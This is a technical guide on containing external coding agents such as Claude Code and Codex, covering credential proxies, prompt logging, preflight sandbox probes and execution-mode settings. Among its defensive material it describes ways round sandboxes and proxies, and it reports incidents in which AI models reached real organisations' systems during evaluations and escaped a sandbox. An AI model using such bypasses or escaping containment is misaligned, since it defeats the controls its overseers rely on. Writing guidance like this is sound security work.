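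Hostile code can still read the gateway token from the job's environment. The token should be less useful to an attacker than a provider key, since it works only with GitLab's gateway and GitLab can limit which models it reaches. Its usefulness also depends on how long it lasts. GitLab lists lifetimes of one or two hours for most of the tokens involved in authentication and about three days for one of them, but does not say which one an external agent receives.

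Tokens can also leak through logs. The test instructions for GitLab's original change had the job print the gateway token in its log to show that the feature worked. A host should avoid this in real use, because anyone who can read the log can copy the token and use it while it is valid.

The gateway protects only the model credential. In GitLab's examples, the job also holds a GitLab token, which it writes into a settings file and the repository's address so that the agent can push code. GitLab limits what this token can do, but hostile code could still copy it. GitHub's design is safer on this point because the agent never has a token that can write to the repository.

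OpenShell gives the agent no useful token at all. When Claude Code sends a call to `inference.local`, a router does the following, as NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* explains:

1. It refuses any request that does not match the kinds of inference call the configured provider supports.
2. It removes the agent's credential and all headers except a short approved list, which for Anthropic has two entries.
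3. It adds the real credential.
4. It replaces the model that the agent asked for with the one the host has configured.
5. It forwards the request to the configured provider or to a model on the host's own network.

The user starts Claude Code with a dummy key such as `unused` and the `--bare` option, which skips the subscription login. Changes to the credential or the model reach running sandboxes within about five seconds.

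All sandboxes under one OpenShell gateway share the same provider and model, so a host that uses different models for different tasks needs several gateways. The router handles only calls to `inference.local`. If the network policy also allows `api.anthropic.com`, a program can bypass the router and call Anthropic directly, so the host should leave that address off the allowlist.

A gateway can also accept users' own subscriptions, as does the AI Gateway from Coder, a company that sells managed development environments. Coder's *Authentication* says that users can bring a provider key or a Claude or ChatGPT subscription, and the gateway can still see the traffic. The agent then sends two credentials, one for the gateway and one that the gateway passes on to the provider. If the user hasn't supplied a provider credential, Coder uses the administrator's key. With a subscription, the agent again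 holds the user's login, so hostile code could steal it.

### The options compared

| | Agent's own login | Proxy adds the key | Gateway issues a token | `inference.local` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What hostile code can steal | The key or login, usable until somebody revokes it | No key, but it can make calls during the episode | A token that works only with the gateway, until it expires | No key, but it can make calls to the configured model during the episode |
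| Can the host log prompts? | Only as the agent reports them | Yes, at the proxy | Yes, if the host runs the gateway | Yes, at the router |
| Can the host cap spending? | Only through the provider's limits or the agent's own | Yes, if the proxy counts usage | Yes, if the gateway counts usage | Yes, if the router counts usage; the host can also pick a cheaper model |
| How does the host end access? | Stop the agent and revoke the credential | Remove the key from the proxy | Refuse the token | Change the stored credential |
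| Do subscription logins work? | Yes | In local Docker sandboxes, but not in GitHub Agentic Workflows | Not with GitLab's tokens; yes if the gateway forwards users' logins, as Coder's does | Not in the documented setup for Claude Code |

The logging and spending entries list what each position makes possible, but a host may have to build those functions itself. GitLab runs its own gateway, so the customer sees only what GitLab chooses to show.

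For unattended work, a host should keep the credential outside the sandbox, either in a proxy or behind a router like OpenShell's. It should also use a dedicated provider key and set a spending limit on the account, so that a mistake in the proxy cannot run up an unlimited bill. Letting the agent hold its own login is easier to justify when a developer is watching it and wants to use an existing subscription.

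### The provider still receives the code

None of these arrangements stops the agent from sending source code to the model provider. In the running example, Claude Code reads `report.py` and `test_report.py` after the third inference call, so the fourth call contains the text of both files. The fifth normally does too, because each call repeats the conversation so far. Claude Code sends some code even earlier, when it passes the model the `pytest` output, which includes the lines around a failure.

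The sandbox allows all of this because the model cannot fix code it has not received. A filter in the proxy could look for obvious secrets, such as strings formatted like API keys, but it could not easily determine which source files the task needs.

The host's best protection is to limit what the agent can read. Files the agent can't read stay out of the prompts, so a host should give it one repository instead of a home directory containing many, and keep passwords and customer data out of that repository. The provider's terms govern what happens to the code that does end up in the prompts.

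A gateway may route prompts through another company. In GitLab's example, prompts go through GitLab's cloud service on their way to Anthropic. That changes little for a customer whose repository is already on GitLab.com, but it matters to one that runs GitLab on its own servers to keep code in-house.

If no outside company may see the code, the model has to run on machines that the host controls. NVIDIA's `inference.local` can send requests to a local model server such as Ollama, although a model small enough to run locally may do the task less well. The host also has to check that the model itself runs locally, because Ollama also offers cloud-hosted models, whose names end in `:cloud`. Prompts to those models would leave the network even though the server looks local.

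Prompt logs also need protection, because a full log contains a copy of every file the agent read, including any secrets in them. GitHub says its API proxy logs metadata, which is enough to count calls and trace unusual activity. A host that needs the full text for investigations should restrict who can read it and delete it after a fixed period.

### Recording a run that the host only partly sees

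Even with good logs, the host sees some parts of an episode directly, has only the agent's reports of others, and misses the rest. A record that doesn't distinguish these can mislead readers, so *externagent* marks each action as *enforced* by the host, *attested* by the agent or *unobserved*.

As the episode runs, the package turns each line that Codex prints into an event, such as progress, text or an error, and labels it with a tier. It also keeps the original line so an investigator can check the interpretation. It records any line it does not recognise as an attested event. At the end, the package counts the events in each tier. The host cannot observe the model's reasoning, so the record excludes it from the count and lists it separately as a gap.

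A call's tier depends on how the host set up the episode. The table classifies the running example under three arrangements. The last is hypothetical for Claude Code, because *externagent* has a bridge only for Codex.

| Part of the example | Own login, no proxy | Proxies for the model key and other traffic | The same proxies and a tool bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host starts Claude Code | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
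| Five inference calls | Unobserved | Enforced | Enforced |
| Seven tool calls | Attested | Attested | Enforced |
| `pip` downloads `tabulate` | Unobserved | Enforced | Enforced |
| `pytest` runs the repository's code | Unobserved | Unobserved | Unobserved |
| Final text and token usage | Attested | Attested, but the host can check the usage | Attested, but the host can check the usage |

*externagent* doesn't fit any of these columns exactly, because its bridge controls tool calls but not inference calls. Its documentation describes Codex's connection to OpenAI as "unobserved-but-contained". A host may have either containment or observation without the other.

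"Enforced" also applies only to what the checkpoint examined. For the download, the proxy checked that `pip` was contacting an allowed server, but nobody checked that `tabulate` was safe. For an inference call, the proxy controls the destination and the account, while Claude Code decides what the prompt contains. A useful record would therefore include which check each action passed.

An inference log makes the attested tool calls easier to check. Anthropic's reply contains the command that the model proposed, and Claude Code's next request contains the output it reports for that command. The host can compare both with the reports that Claude Code streamed to it. A mismatch would strongly suggest that something was wrong, but a match is weaker evidence that the reports are accurate, because Claude Code supplies both the streamed report and the output in the next request.

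Who wrote an entry also matters in GitHub's logs. The firewall, API proxy and MCP gateway write their logs outside the agent's container, so those logs are good evidence of what passed through them. GitHub also records sensitive actions inside the container, but an attacker who controlled it might be able to tamper with those entries, so they are best treated as attested.

The code that `pytest` runs is the hardest part for the host to observe. If a hostile test tries to read the developer's SSH keys, the sandbox may block the attempt without notifying the host, and the episode will look normal. Operating systems can log blocked operations, and a host should collect those logs where it can. The logs would not show what the test did with files it was allowed to read, so the record should mark that part of the run as unobserved instead of leaving it blank.

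## How can a host check the sandbox before it starts the agent?

Before starting the agent, a host can run a *preflight check*, which tests that the sandbox exists and blocks what it should. Every protection described so far depends on the sandbox working on the agent's machine. That machine may lack a package, its settings may forbid namespaces, or a mistake in the policy may leave the network open. If these problems are discovered only in the logs, the agent has already run unprotected.

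### Four levels of check

| Check | What the host does in the running example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Asks `bwrap` (bubblewrap) and `socat` for their version numbers | Whether this machine lets them create a sandbox |
| Creation | Runs a harmless command, such as `ls`, in a sandbox | Whether the sandbox blocks anything |
| Denial | Tries forbidden actions inside the sandbox, such as contacting an outside server | Whether the agent can still do its work |
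| Access | Tries permitted actions inside the sandbox, including an inference call | Anything that nobody thought to test |

An installation check is easy to automate. GitLab shows customers how to add Anthropic's sandbox runtime to their own container images, with a build step that runs `srt --version`. This step catches a failed download, but it runs when somebody builds the image, perhaps weeks before the agent starts and on a different machine.

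A host can also check the agent's version. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes how to isolate coding agents for a framework whose users handle unpublished security reports. Its verification step fails if Claude Code is older than a set minimum, because older releases may lack the permission and sandbox behaviour the setup relies on.

The host also needs to check that it can create a sandbox. On Ubuntu 24.04, for example, Bubblewrap can be present and report its version correctly while AppArmor prevents it from creating a user namespace. GitLab's jobs look for `srt` and then test whether it can create a sandbox. If only the second test fails, the job logs that it found the runtime but has insufficient privileges.

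A successful creation check shows little about how strong the sandbox is, because `ls` gives the same output in a strict sandbox and in one that blocks nothing. Claude Code's weaker mode for containers would also pass, although Anthropic says this mode considerably reduces security. The same settings can also produce different sandboxes on different systems. According to Apache Magpie, Claude Code's list of permitted Unix sockets works on macOS but has no effect on Linux, where all Unix sockets are blocked. A result from a developer's Mac therefore doesn't apply to a Linux build server.

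Access checks can also catch a sandbox that blocks too much. In June 2026, projects with GitLab's default setup could not start flows (GitLab's automated agent tasks) while the sandbox was on. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) traces this to a configuration change. The sandbox's proxy did not support requests to open a WebSocket, a long-lived two-way connection, so a test that only fetched a web page would probably have passed.

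A host should test the inference call with the agent itself, since another program might use a different encryption library. Apache Magpie reports that on macOS 26 the sandbox's proxy is incompatible with one of Apple's encryption libraries. A link checker that uses this library failed on every external address, even though the certificates were valid.

An access check can also reveal settings that conflict with the sandbox. GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* describes flows that tried to contact MCP servers named in a repository's settings. The sandbox blocked those servers, causing time-wasting retries and confusing errors in the logs. A host can test the configured servers before starting the agent and either allow those the task needs or remove them from the agent's settings.

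### Machines that were supposed to be offline

Denial checks matter because people can be wrong about what a machine can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a mistake. Some of Anthropic's tests ran on machines provided by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. According to its prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected without either company knowing.

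In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the open connection had gone unnoticed for about three months.

The simplest way to check for this problem beforehand is to try to reach an outside server from inside the machine and cancel the run if the server replies. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Installation and creation checks would not have found it, because the machines were running normally. Reviewing the plans might not have found it either, since Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access.

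The prompt probably made things worse. Claude had read that it was offline, so it initially mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude might have acted differently if the prompt had said that internet access was available. A host should test that an agent is offline before telling it so. In most coding tasks, the host can leave internet access out of the prompt.

### How to write a useful probe

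A *probe* is a single test within a preflight check. Davidovich and colleagues ran a set of probes in each sandbox before the agent started. Their main comparison included more than 6,400 scored trials under restricted policies, so the check had to run without a person watching. It used three kinds of probe:

- *Direct probes* try each operation that the policy forbids, such as writing to a protected folder.
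- *Adversarial probes* look for a way around a restriction. They try nested shells, child processes, numerical addresses and unusual ports.
- *Enablement probes* confirm that permitted operations still work.

Hosts are probably most likely to skip the adversarial probes. Suppose a proxy refuses requests for `example.com`, but the sandbox still allows direct connections. A direct probe that follows the proxy settings gets the expected refusal and passes. An adversarial probe that connects to the server's IP address reaches it, which shows that the agent can bypass the proxy.

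A probe also needs an exact expected result, because an action can fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. A write fails if the disk is full, and a connection fails if the server is down. If the host accepts any failure as proof of protection, an unprotected machine could pass. Under the strictest policy in the study, each restriction produces a recognisable error:

| Forbidden action | Result |
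|---|---|
| Request a blocked domain through the proxy | HTTP 403, "forbidden" |
| Connect without the proxy | Connection refused |
| Write to a protected folder | `EROFS`, "read-only file system" |
| Mount a disk, change firewall rules or open a raw network socket | `EPERM`, "operation not permitted" |

A host can strengthen the evidence by first running the same action outside the sandbox, where it should succeed. In the running example, the user's account can normally write to its home directory. If a write works outside the sandbox and fails inside, the sandbox is the likely cause. For network probes, the host can run its own test server and confirm that it can reach the server from outside the sandbox. Using its own server also avoids sending test traffic to somebody else's machine.

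When a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the attempt as an infrastructure error, did not count it against the agent, and started again in a fresh sandbox. It makes sense for a host to retry too, because some faults are temporary, but it should limit the number of attempts. If it retries until a check passes, it may accept a sandbox with an intermittent fault.

The researchers also made sure the probes left no files behind. Leftover files could influence the agent in a benchmark or end up in a pull request during ordinary work.

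A host that copies these probes should add some that test read access. The policy in the study protected files from changes but left them readable everywhere, so there was no need to test whether the agent could read SSH keys.

### What existing systems do when a check fails

| System | What it checks | Default response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's command sandbox | Whether the sandbox can start | Warns and runs commands unsandboxed |
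| GitLab's flows | Whether `srt` exists and can create a sandbox | Warns and runs the flow unsandboxed |
| *externagent*, part of Flynn | Whether the machine's containment meets a minimum | Refuses to start the episode |
| The study by Davidovich and colleagues | Whether forbidden actions fail and permitted ones succeed | Discards the sandbox and tries a fresh one |

The `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code refuse instead, and Anthropic intends it for organisations that require sandboxing. Its documentation gives two reasons a sandbox might not start: missing dependencies and an unsupported platform. Ubuntu's AppArmor restriction doesn't quite fit either, so although the setting should catch it, a host should test the setting on an affected machine before relying on it.

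The setting also doesn't guarantee that every command runs inside the sandbox. Apache Magpie's configuration excludes `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, from the sandbox because the sandbox blocks the credentials it needs. Claude Code applies this exclusion only if the whole command line consists of `gh` and `cd` commands. Adding a pipe or a redirection puts `gh` back inside the sandbox. The result of probing one form of the command could therefore be wrong for another.

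If an administrator or group owner requires the sandbox, a GitLab job fails instead of running the flow without network limits. A project cannot turn off this requirement in its own configuration file.

GitLab acknowledges that this requirement cannot guarantee isolation for projects with their own container image or setup script. It checks for a command called `srt`, but those projects control which program has that name. A host should supply the sandbox program from a location that neither the project nor the agent can change. Denial probes from the host would also help, because they test what the sandbox blocks, whatever program created it.

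GitLab's requirement probably does not cover external agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The sandbox documentation describes protection for "remote flows", and the setting is labelled "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". The release notes for GitLab 19.0 mention flows and external agents separately, describing a trigger that runs "the flow or external agent". GitLab also warns that external agents get less network isolation than its own agents, which fits this reading.

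With the requirement on, a customer can test whether the sandbox is working by starting an external agent's job and having it request a harmless address that is not on the allowlist. Until the sandbox refuses that request, it is safer to assume that the agent is running without a sandbox.

### Flynn's minimum, and its exception

Flynn is stricter. The host sets the minimum containment that *externagent* requires before starting an episode. If the host sets no minimum, *externagent* requires kernel-enforced containment.

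Flynn's *sandbox* package ranks containment in six grades. The lowest, a *process jail*, confines file operations to a directory but has no kernel enforcement. The next five are kernel-enforced limits, containers, kernels that run as ordinary programs (like gVisor), small VMs, and remote machines. If a sandbox does not report a grade, Flynn treats it as the lowest.

For a sandbox on the user's own machine, Flynn bases the grade on the options in use and the platform's support for them. This confirms that the right mechanisms are available, but Flynn doesn't try a forbidden action. The grade also doesn't cover network access, so a sandbox with an open network can still count as kernel-enforced. Flynn handles the network separately and won't launch a program if the host requests network limits that the platform can't enforce.

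The containment tests that ionalpha mentions run on the project's build machines, so they do not show that a particular user's laptop will block the same actions.

The default minimum is also lower than Flynn's own rules suggest. *externagent* labels the external agent untrusted, and the *sandbox* package requires a VM for untrusted code and kernel-enforced limits for "semi-trusted" code. A host can raise the minimum, but episodes might then fail to start, because ionalpha lists the VM grade as on its roadmap.

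Before an episode, Flynn runs short commands to find out which version of Codex is installed, what options it has, and whether the user has logged in. These commands are the one exception to Flynn's minimum. If the machine cannot provide kernel-enforced containment, they still run in the process jail. Any network limits the host has set stay in force.

This difference is reasonable because the commands are far less risky than an episode. The host chooses them in advance, and Codex receives no task and makes no inference calls, so there is no model for a prompt injection to influence. The host can also set a time limit so a stuck command does not block the check.

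Refusing these commands would also make problems harder to diagnose, because a user with an unsuitable machine could not find out whether Codex was missing, outdated or logged out. A successful version check does not let the agent run, because the package still applies the minimum before starting an episode.

Some risk remains because even a version check runs the vendor's program. If an attacker has replaced that program, the version command could do harm under the weaker limits. To reduce this risk, a host can verify the program's checksum before running it.

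### A preflight check for the running example

The procedure below assumes that Claude Code runs in a process sandbox on Linux, with the provider-and-mirror policy from earlier. `TEST_SERVER` is a server that the host controls and the policy does not allow. The *launcher* is a small program that the host supplies and stores where the agent cannot change it.

```
function start_episode(task):
    start a timer; refuse if the check takes over 2 minutes

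    # Outside the sandbox: installation
    require a version number from bwrap and from socat
    require claude to be at least MINIMUM_VERSION

    # Outside the sandbox: these actions must succeed
    create ~/.ssh/preflight-marker and read it
    write ~/preflight-test, then delete it
    connect to TEST_SERVER

    # Creation: the launcher starts first, without the agent
    box = create_sandbox(policy, first_program = launcher)
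    if box was not created: refuse

    # Inside the sandbox: denial probes, then access probes
    for probe in PROBES:
        result = launcher.run(probe, time_limit = 30 seconds)
        save(probe, result)
        if result is not exactly probe.expected: refuse

    delete the preflight files and confirm that they are gone
    launcher.replace_itself_with(claude, task)

function refuse:
    destroy the sandbox and delete the preflight files
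    report which step failed
    do not start the agent, with or without a sandbox
```

If any required step fails, times out or gives an unclear answer, the host refuses. The probes run in this order:

| Probe inside the sandbox | Expected result | What another result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Write `~/preflight-test` | `EROFS` | The agent can change shell startup files |
| Read `~/.ssh/preflight-marker` | `ENOENT`, "no such file" | The agent can read SSH keys |
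| Write a file in `.git/hooks` | `EROFS` | The agent can leave code that runs later |
| Mount a filesystem | `EPERM` | The launcher kept privileges it should have dropped |
| Connect to `TEST_SERVER` by numerical address | "Network is unreachable" | A route bypasses the proxy |
| Repeat that connection from Python, started by a shell | "Network is unreachable" | Child processes have wider access |
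| Ask the proxy for `TEST_SERVER` by name | HTTP 403 | The allowlist is too broad |
| Send an inference request from Python | HTTP 403 from the proxy | The rule for the model provider is not limited to Claude Code |
| Send an empty POST request to the package mirror | HTTP 403 from the proxy | The mirror accepts uploads |
| Write and delete a file in the project | Success | Claude Code cannot fix `report.py` |
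| Download `tabulate` from the mirror with `pip` | Success | The mirror's address or certificate is wrong |
| Ask Claude Code for a one-word reply, with its tools off | A reply | The route, key or proxy is wrong |

The host should check the proxy's log to confirm that the proxy refused the two requests to permitted servers that got 403 responses, because a server can return the same error. If the model provider returned the 403, the Python request got through and the probe has failed.

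The inference call comes last so that the denial probes have passed before Claude Code first does any work with its model. Claude Code should make this call from an empty folder so that it does not load the repository's settings or hooks. Only Claude Code can make this call, because the policy blocks other programs from contacting the provider.

A time limit prevents a probe from hanging, but a timeout is not evidence that the sandbox blocked anything, because the server may just have been slow. Some firewalls discard forbidden traffic without replying, so every probe that checks whether network access is blocked times out. The host should configure such a firewall to reject the traffic with an error instead.

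The host should report containment failures separately from ordinary outages. If every denial probe passes but the model provider is overloaded, the host should report that the model is unavailable. A message such as "sandbox check failed" could lead the user to turn off a working sandbox.

The expected errors depend on how the host builds its sandbox. Davidovich and colleagues' firewall refuses direct connections, while a network namespace with no outside route makes the server unreachable. On macOS, Seatbelt normally returns `EPERM` for a forbidden read or write. A host that supports several systems needs a separate list of expected results for each.

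Most of these probes should finish almost immediately, and the inference call will usually be the slowest. The whole check will probably add a few seconds to an episode that lasts several minutes, so the host can run it before every episode.

### The check and the agent must share a sandbox

If the host tests one sandbox and then creates another for the agent, the second may differ. A setting could change in between, or the second launch could fail and fall back to an unprotected run. The launcher avoids this by staying in the tested sandbox and replacing itself with Claude Code. On Linux, Claude Code then keeps the launcher's namespaces and filters.

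AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation* explains that the Open Container Initiative standard separates creating a container from starting the program in it. The container software must apply all the settings before the program starts. If it can't apply one, it must not create the container, because the result would be weaker than the host asked for.

When the agent sandboxes its own commands, the host has a harder time checking that sandbox, because a probe the host runs separately tests a different one. The host could ask Claude Code to run the probes, but it would then be trusting the program it wants to contain. A process sandbox is easier to verify because the host can test it before the agent's loop starts.

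Conditions can also change after the agent starts. In OpenShell, for example, an operator can approve a new network destination during an episode. A host can prevent such changes until the episode ends, or treat each change as a new policy that needs its own check. Once the agent is running, however, hostile code might interfere with probes inside the sandbox, so logs from the proxy, which runs outside it, are more reliable.

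### What the probes can miss

A passed probe is evidence only about the action it tests. Even if a write to `~/preflight-test` fails, `~/.config` could still be writable through a separate rule. Davidovich and colleagues tested every restriction they had configured, which is a good standard for a host to follow. A program can generate many of these probes from the policy file, so that a new rule also gets a test.

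Probes generated from the policy cannot detect a missing rule, so a host should also keep a fixed list of actions that must fail whatever the policy says. The list could include reading SSH keys, requesting cloud credentials from a metadata address, and connecting to the internet without the proxy.

Neither list is likely to find an unknown flaw in the sandbox. A simple probe could have found the open connection on the evaluation machines in Anthropic's report. But in the incident that OpenAI disclosed the same month, its models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, and the sandbox would probably have passed a routine preflight check. The host therefore still needs a second boundary outside the sandbox and somebody to watch its logs.

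## When should external agents be sandboxed, enabled or disabled?

A host needs a three-way setting that controls whether and how it starts external agents. In *sandboxed mode*, the host starts the agent only inside a sandbox that has passed its preflight check. In *enabled mode*, the host starts the agent without providing a sandbox, and the agent has the permissions of the account that runs it. In *disabled mode*, the host does not start the agent.

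Enabled mode can be confused with Claude Code's `sandbox.enabled` setting, but the two mean almost opposite things. Setting `sandbox.enabled` to `true` turns Claude Code's sandbox on.

### What the host does at launch

| Value of the setting | What the host should do |
|---|---|
| `sandboxed` | Create the sandbox, run the preflight check and start the agent inside |
| `sandboxed`, but the sandbox is missing or fails its check | Refuse, and report which step failed |
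| `enabled` | Start the agent directly, and record that it had no sandbox |
| `disabled` | Refuse, without running the agent's program even to ask for its version |
| Missing | Treat it as `disabled` |
| Misspelt, such as `sandboxd` | Refuse, and name the file that contains the mistake |

In four of these rows, the user may end up without an agent, and each case needs a different message. If an administrator has disabled agents, there is nothing to repair, but if the sandbox failed, installing a package may be enough to fix it.

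A company can override its developers' Claude Code settings by deploying *managed settings* to their machines. Anthropic says that Claude Code treats an invalid managed value for `sandbox.enabled` as `true` and one for `allowUnsandboxedCommands` as `false`, which keeps the sandbox strict. But it ignores an invalid value for `failIfUnavailable`, the setting that prevents Claude Code from running without its sandbox. This keeps one typing mistake from stopping work across a whole company, but it also lets Claude Code run commands unsandboxed on any machine that lacks bubblewrap.

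Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime is a better model for a host. If its default settings file is invalid, the runtime doesn't start. If the file is missing, the runtime starts with no network access and allows writes to only a few paths. Anthropic therefore warns that starting without an error doesn't prove that the runtime loaded the user's settings.

### Why a failed sandbox must end in refusal

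When a sandboxed launch fails, the host must not fall back to enabled mode, because that would leave an agent whose approval prompts are off with no protection.

A fallback also lets a fault switch an agent from sandboxed to enabled mode, a change that only an authorized person should make. A missing package can cause the switch, and so can an attacker who makes the sandbox fail. In GitLab's own flows, for example, a project can trigger the fallback by supplying a container image without the sandbox runtime, unless an administrator has required the sandbox.

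GitLab argues that its fallback keeps flows running while a warning alerts the customer. This helps if a system update breaks bubblewrap on every build server, because a host that refuses to run agents unsandboxed would stop them all. But most agent work can wait a few hours or go to a person, and a source code leak can't be undone. A host that can't accept the interruption could keep a second kind of sandbox ready, such as a container, and run the same preflight check on it.

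A user may still have a good reason to run the agent without a sandbox. The host should then require a separate change of mode, record who made it, and start a new episode. A "continue anyway" button in the error message would be too easy to click, for the same reasons that approval prompts are.

The rule also applies once the agent is running. Anthropic says that if `failIfUnavailable` is on and Claude Code's sandbox passes the startup check but then fails to initialise, the session stays open and Claude Code refuses every sandboxed command. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud are an exception. They can start anyway, with a warning, and do not enforce the file and network rules in the sandbox settings, so a host that uses these sessions has to rely on the cloud environment's limits instead.

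### How existing products compare

These vendors do not use the three modes to describe their products, so the mapping below is an interpretation. It shows what happens under default settings when a host starts an agent or a customer uses a platform.

| Product | Default | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sandbox off | Enabled |
| Snowflake's Cortex Code CLI, a command-line coding agent | Sandbox off | Enabled |
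| Codex | Codex sandboxes its commands and gives them no network access | Enabled, with a sandbox that the agent supplies |
| GitLab external agents | Switch on, but GitLab has to grant access first; limited isolation | Disabled until granted, then enabled |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Agent in a container behind a firewall | Sandboxed |
| OpenShell | Agent in a sandbox with a fixed file policy | Sandboxed |

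Codex counts as enabled because the host has not supplied its own boundary. In practice, OpenAI's default is much safer than Claude Code's. Snowflake is closer to Claude Code. Its sandbox is off by default, and when a user turns it on, commands that cannot run inside it may still run on the host.

makandra, a software agency, lists three choices in Claude Code's sandbox menu: a sandbox with automatic approval, a sandbox with the usual prompts, and no sandbox. This looks like a three-way setting, but it offers two kinds of sandbox and no disabled mode. A menu inside the agent appears only after somebody has started the agent, so disabled mode has to come from the host or from the company's control over which programs its machines can run.

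GitLab comes closer, with two switches. When "Allow external agents" is off, users cannot create or run external agents, but GitLab's own agents stay available. The other switch requires a sandbox, but probably only for GitLab's own flows. For external agents, the customer can therefore choose between disabled mode and something close to enabled mode.

The first switch arrived in GitLab 19.0 and was on by default, according to GitLab's July 2026 documentation. Even with it on, a feature flag limits external agents to verified customers, who must contact GitLab support for access, and a project maintainer must then enable each agent. Enabling an agent in one project also enables it in the project's top-level group, so other projects can add it more easily.

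GitHub's "strict mode" is on by default and requires workflows to use named groups of domains in their allowlists instead of individual domains, according to GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide*. The containers and firewall, not strict mode, contain the agent. In the running example, strict mode would accept the whole `python` group but reject `packages.example.com`, the host's own package mirror. The workflow file must set `strict: false` to use the mirror, even though the mirror is the safer choice. A host should therefore judge a GitHub workflow by its allowlist and not by whether strict mode is on.

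Editors that start agents through the Agent Client Protocol use enabled mode unless they add a sandbox, because the protocol does not provide one. Some agents, such as Codex, include their own sandbox.

### Who may change the mode

The company, the user and the repository may each have a settings file. The repository's file is convenient because it comes with the code, but it is the least trustworthy. Anyone who gets a change merged can edit it, and the agent may be able to as well. A developer who clones a stranger's project also gets the stranger's settings. If this file could loosen the policy, an attacker could use it to turn off the sandbox and then have the agent run the project's tests.

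A repository file should therefore be able to tighten the policy but never loosen it. A malicious file can then at most stop the agent from working, which is annoying but does little harm.

GitLab lets administrators choose between two sets of rules for its own flows. The choice determines what a project can change in its `agent-config.yml` file:

| What the project's file does | Flexible rules | Strict rules |
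|---|---|---|
| Allows another domain | GitLab adds it to the administrator's list | GitLab ignores it |
| Blocks another domain | GitLab adds it | GitLab adds it |
| Turns on the recommended domains or access to all Unix sockets | Overrides the administrator | No effect if the administrator has them off |
| Turns either of these off | Overrides the administrator | Takes effect |

The strict rules follow the principle exactly. The flexible rules can suit a company whose maintainers review `agent-config.yml` as carefully as deployment scripts, but are a poor choice for projects that accept changes from strangers.

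Anthropic has reduced what a repository can do in Claude Code. Before version 2.1.257, a project's settings could start a session in `bypassPermissions` mode, where Claude Code runs everything without asking. Before version 2.1.285, a project could also turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had turned them off. Current versions prevent both, which is another reason for a host to require a minimum version.

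An administrator can make the sandbox *admin-required*, for example by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` in managed settings. Claude Code then ignores anything in a repository's files that would loosen the sandbox. Anthropic says that passing the same value with the `--settings` option has this effect too, so a host can apply it each time it starts Claude Code.

A host program that starts Claude Code through the SDK can also supply its own managed settings, but by default Claude Code ignores them if the company has deployed any of its own. If the company's settings only restrict which models people may use, a host could therefore request a sandbox and not get one. The company can configure Claude Code to combine the two policies. Claude Code then keeps the host's restrictions, but the host's permission rules and allowlists can also widen access unless the company locks those lists.

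Running an agent in a container or virtual machine can also leave it without the company's policy, because managed settings often sit in a file on the developer's machine. Anthropic notes that this file is absent when Claude Cowork runs entirely inside a virtual machine. A host that puts Claude Code in a container or virtual machine should copy the policy into the image, where the agent cannot edit it.

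A developer with administrator rights can edit even a correctly installed policy file. Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code, so the same developer can call the model from another tool that has no such policy.

### When settings conflict

For most preferences, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-ranked source. Anthropic ranks the sources, from highest to lowest, as managed settings, command-line options, local settings, project settings and user settings. A project's value therefore overrides the user's. This works for preferences such as whether to show tips, but it is the wrong way to choose an execution mode, because a repository's settings could override those of the person whose machine is at risk.

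A safer rule is that the strictest setting wins:

```
# disabled is stricter than sandboxed,
# and sandboxed is stricter than enabled

function resolve(company, user, repository):
    if any value is present but is not one of the three modes:
        refuse and name the file
    if company and user are both missing:
        return disabled
    return the strictest value that is present
```

The second test stops a repository's `enabled` setting from activating the agent on any machine where nobody has chosen a mode.

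Suppose the company has chosen `sandboxed`, a developer has chosen `enabled` to avoid a slow build, and the repository's maintainers have chosen `disabled` because it contains signing keys. Because all three values are valid and the company has made a choice, the function returns the strictest value, `disabled`, and the agent does not start. If the maintainers later move the keys and delete their setting, the result becomes `sandboxed`. The developer's preference still has no effect, and the host refuses to start the agent if the machine cannot create a sandbox.

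The table compares this rule with Claude Code's general order, as if Claude Code had a three-way setting:

| Company | User | Repository | Strictest wins | Highest rank wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sandboxed` | `enabled` | `disabled` | `disabled` | `sandboxed` |
| Missing | `sandboxed` | `enabled` | `sandboxed` | `enabled` |
| `enabled` | `sandboxed` | Missing | `sandboxed` | `enabled` |
| Missing | Missing | `enabled` | `disabled` | `enabled` |

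The second and fourth rows are the dangerous ones, because the repository removes a protection that nobody else agreed to give up.

Claude Code already uses the stricter rule for some settings. For example, `strictAllowlist` makes it refuse unlisted network destinations without asking. If either the user's settings or the managed settings turn this on, the other cannot turn it off. Claude Code also combines lists of blocked domains, so anybody can add to them.

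Under this rule, one forgotten file can block an agent that everybody wants to use, so the error message has to identify that file. The rule also makes exceptions harder. A company that sets `enabled` for three developers also puts every colleague who has not chosen a mode into enabled mode. It should deploy a separate policy to those three instead.

### Exceptions that weaken a sandbox

A sandbox can have so many exceptions that the agent is effectively running in enabled mode. The examples below come from Claude Code's command sandbox. These exceptions are much less dangerous if the host also runs the whole agent in a process sandbox, because a command that escapes the command sandbox is still inside the process sandbox.

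*Excluded commands*, such as `docker *`, run outside the sandbox only if every part of the command line qualifies. In current versions, a `cd` anywhere in the line keeps the whole line inside the sandbox, although Apache Magpie's guide describes `cd` as compatible with an exclusion.

These checks prevent accidents, but Anthropic calls exclusion a convenience and not a security boundary. The main danger is a tool that runs files from the project. For example, `docker compose` takes its instructions from a file that Claude can edit, so Claude could write the file and then run it with the user's full permissions. If the developer in the running example excluded `pytest *` because one test needs a local database, every test file in the repository would run unsandboxed.

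Administrators cannot fully lock the list of excluded commands. An admin-required sandbox ignores entries from the repository, but developers can still add their own.

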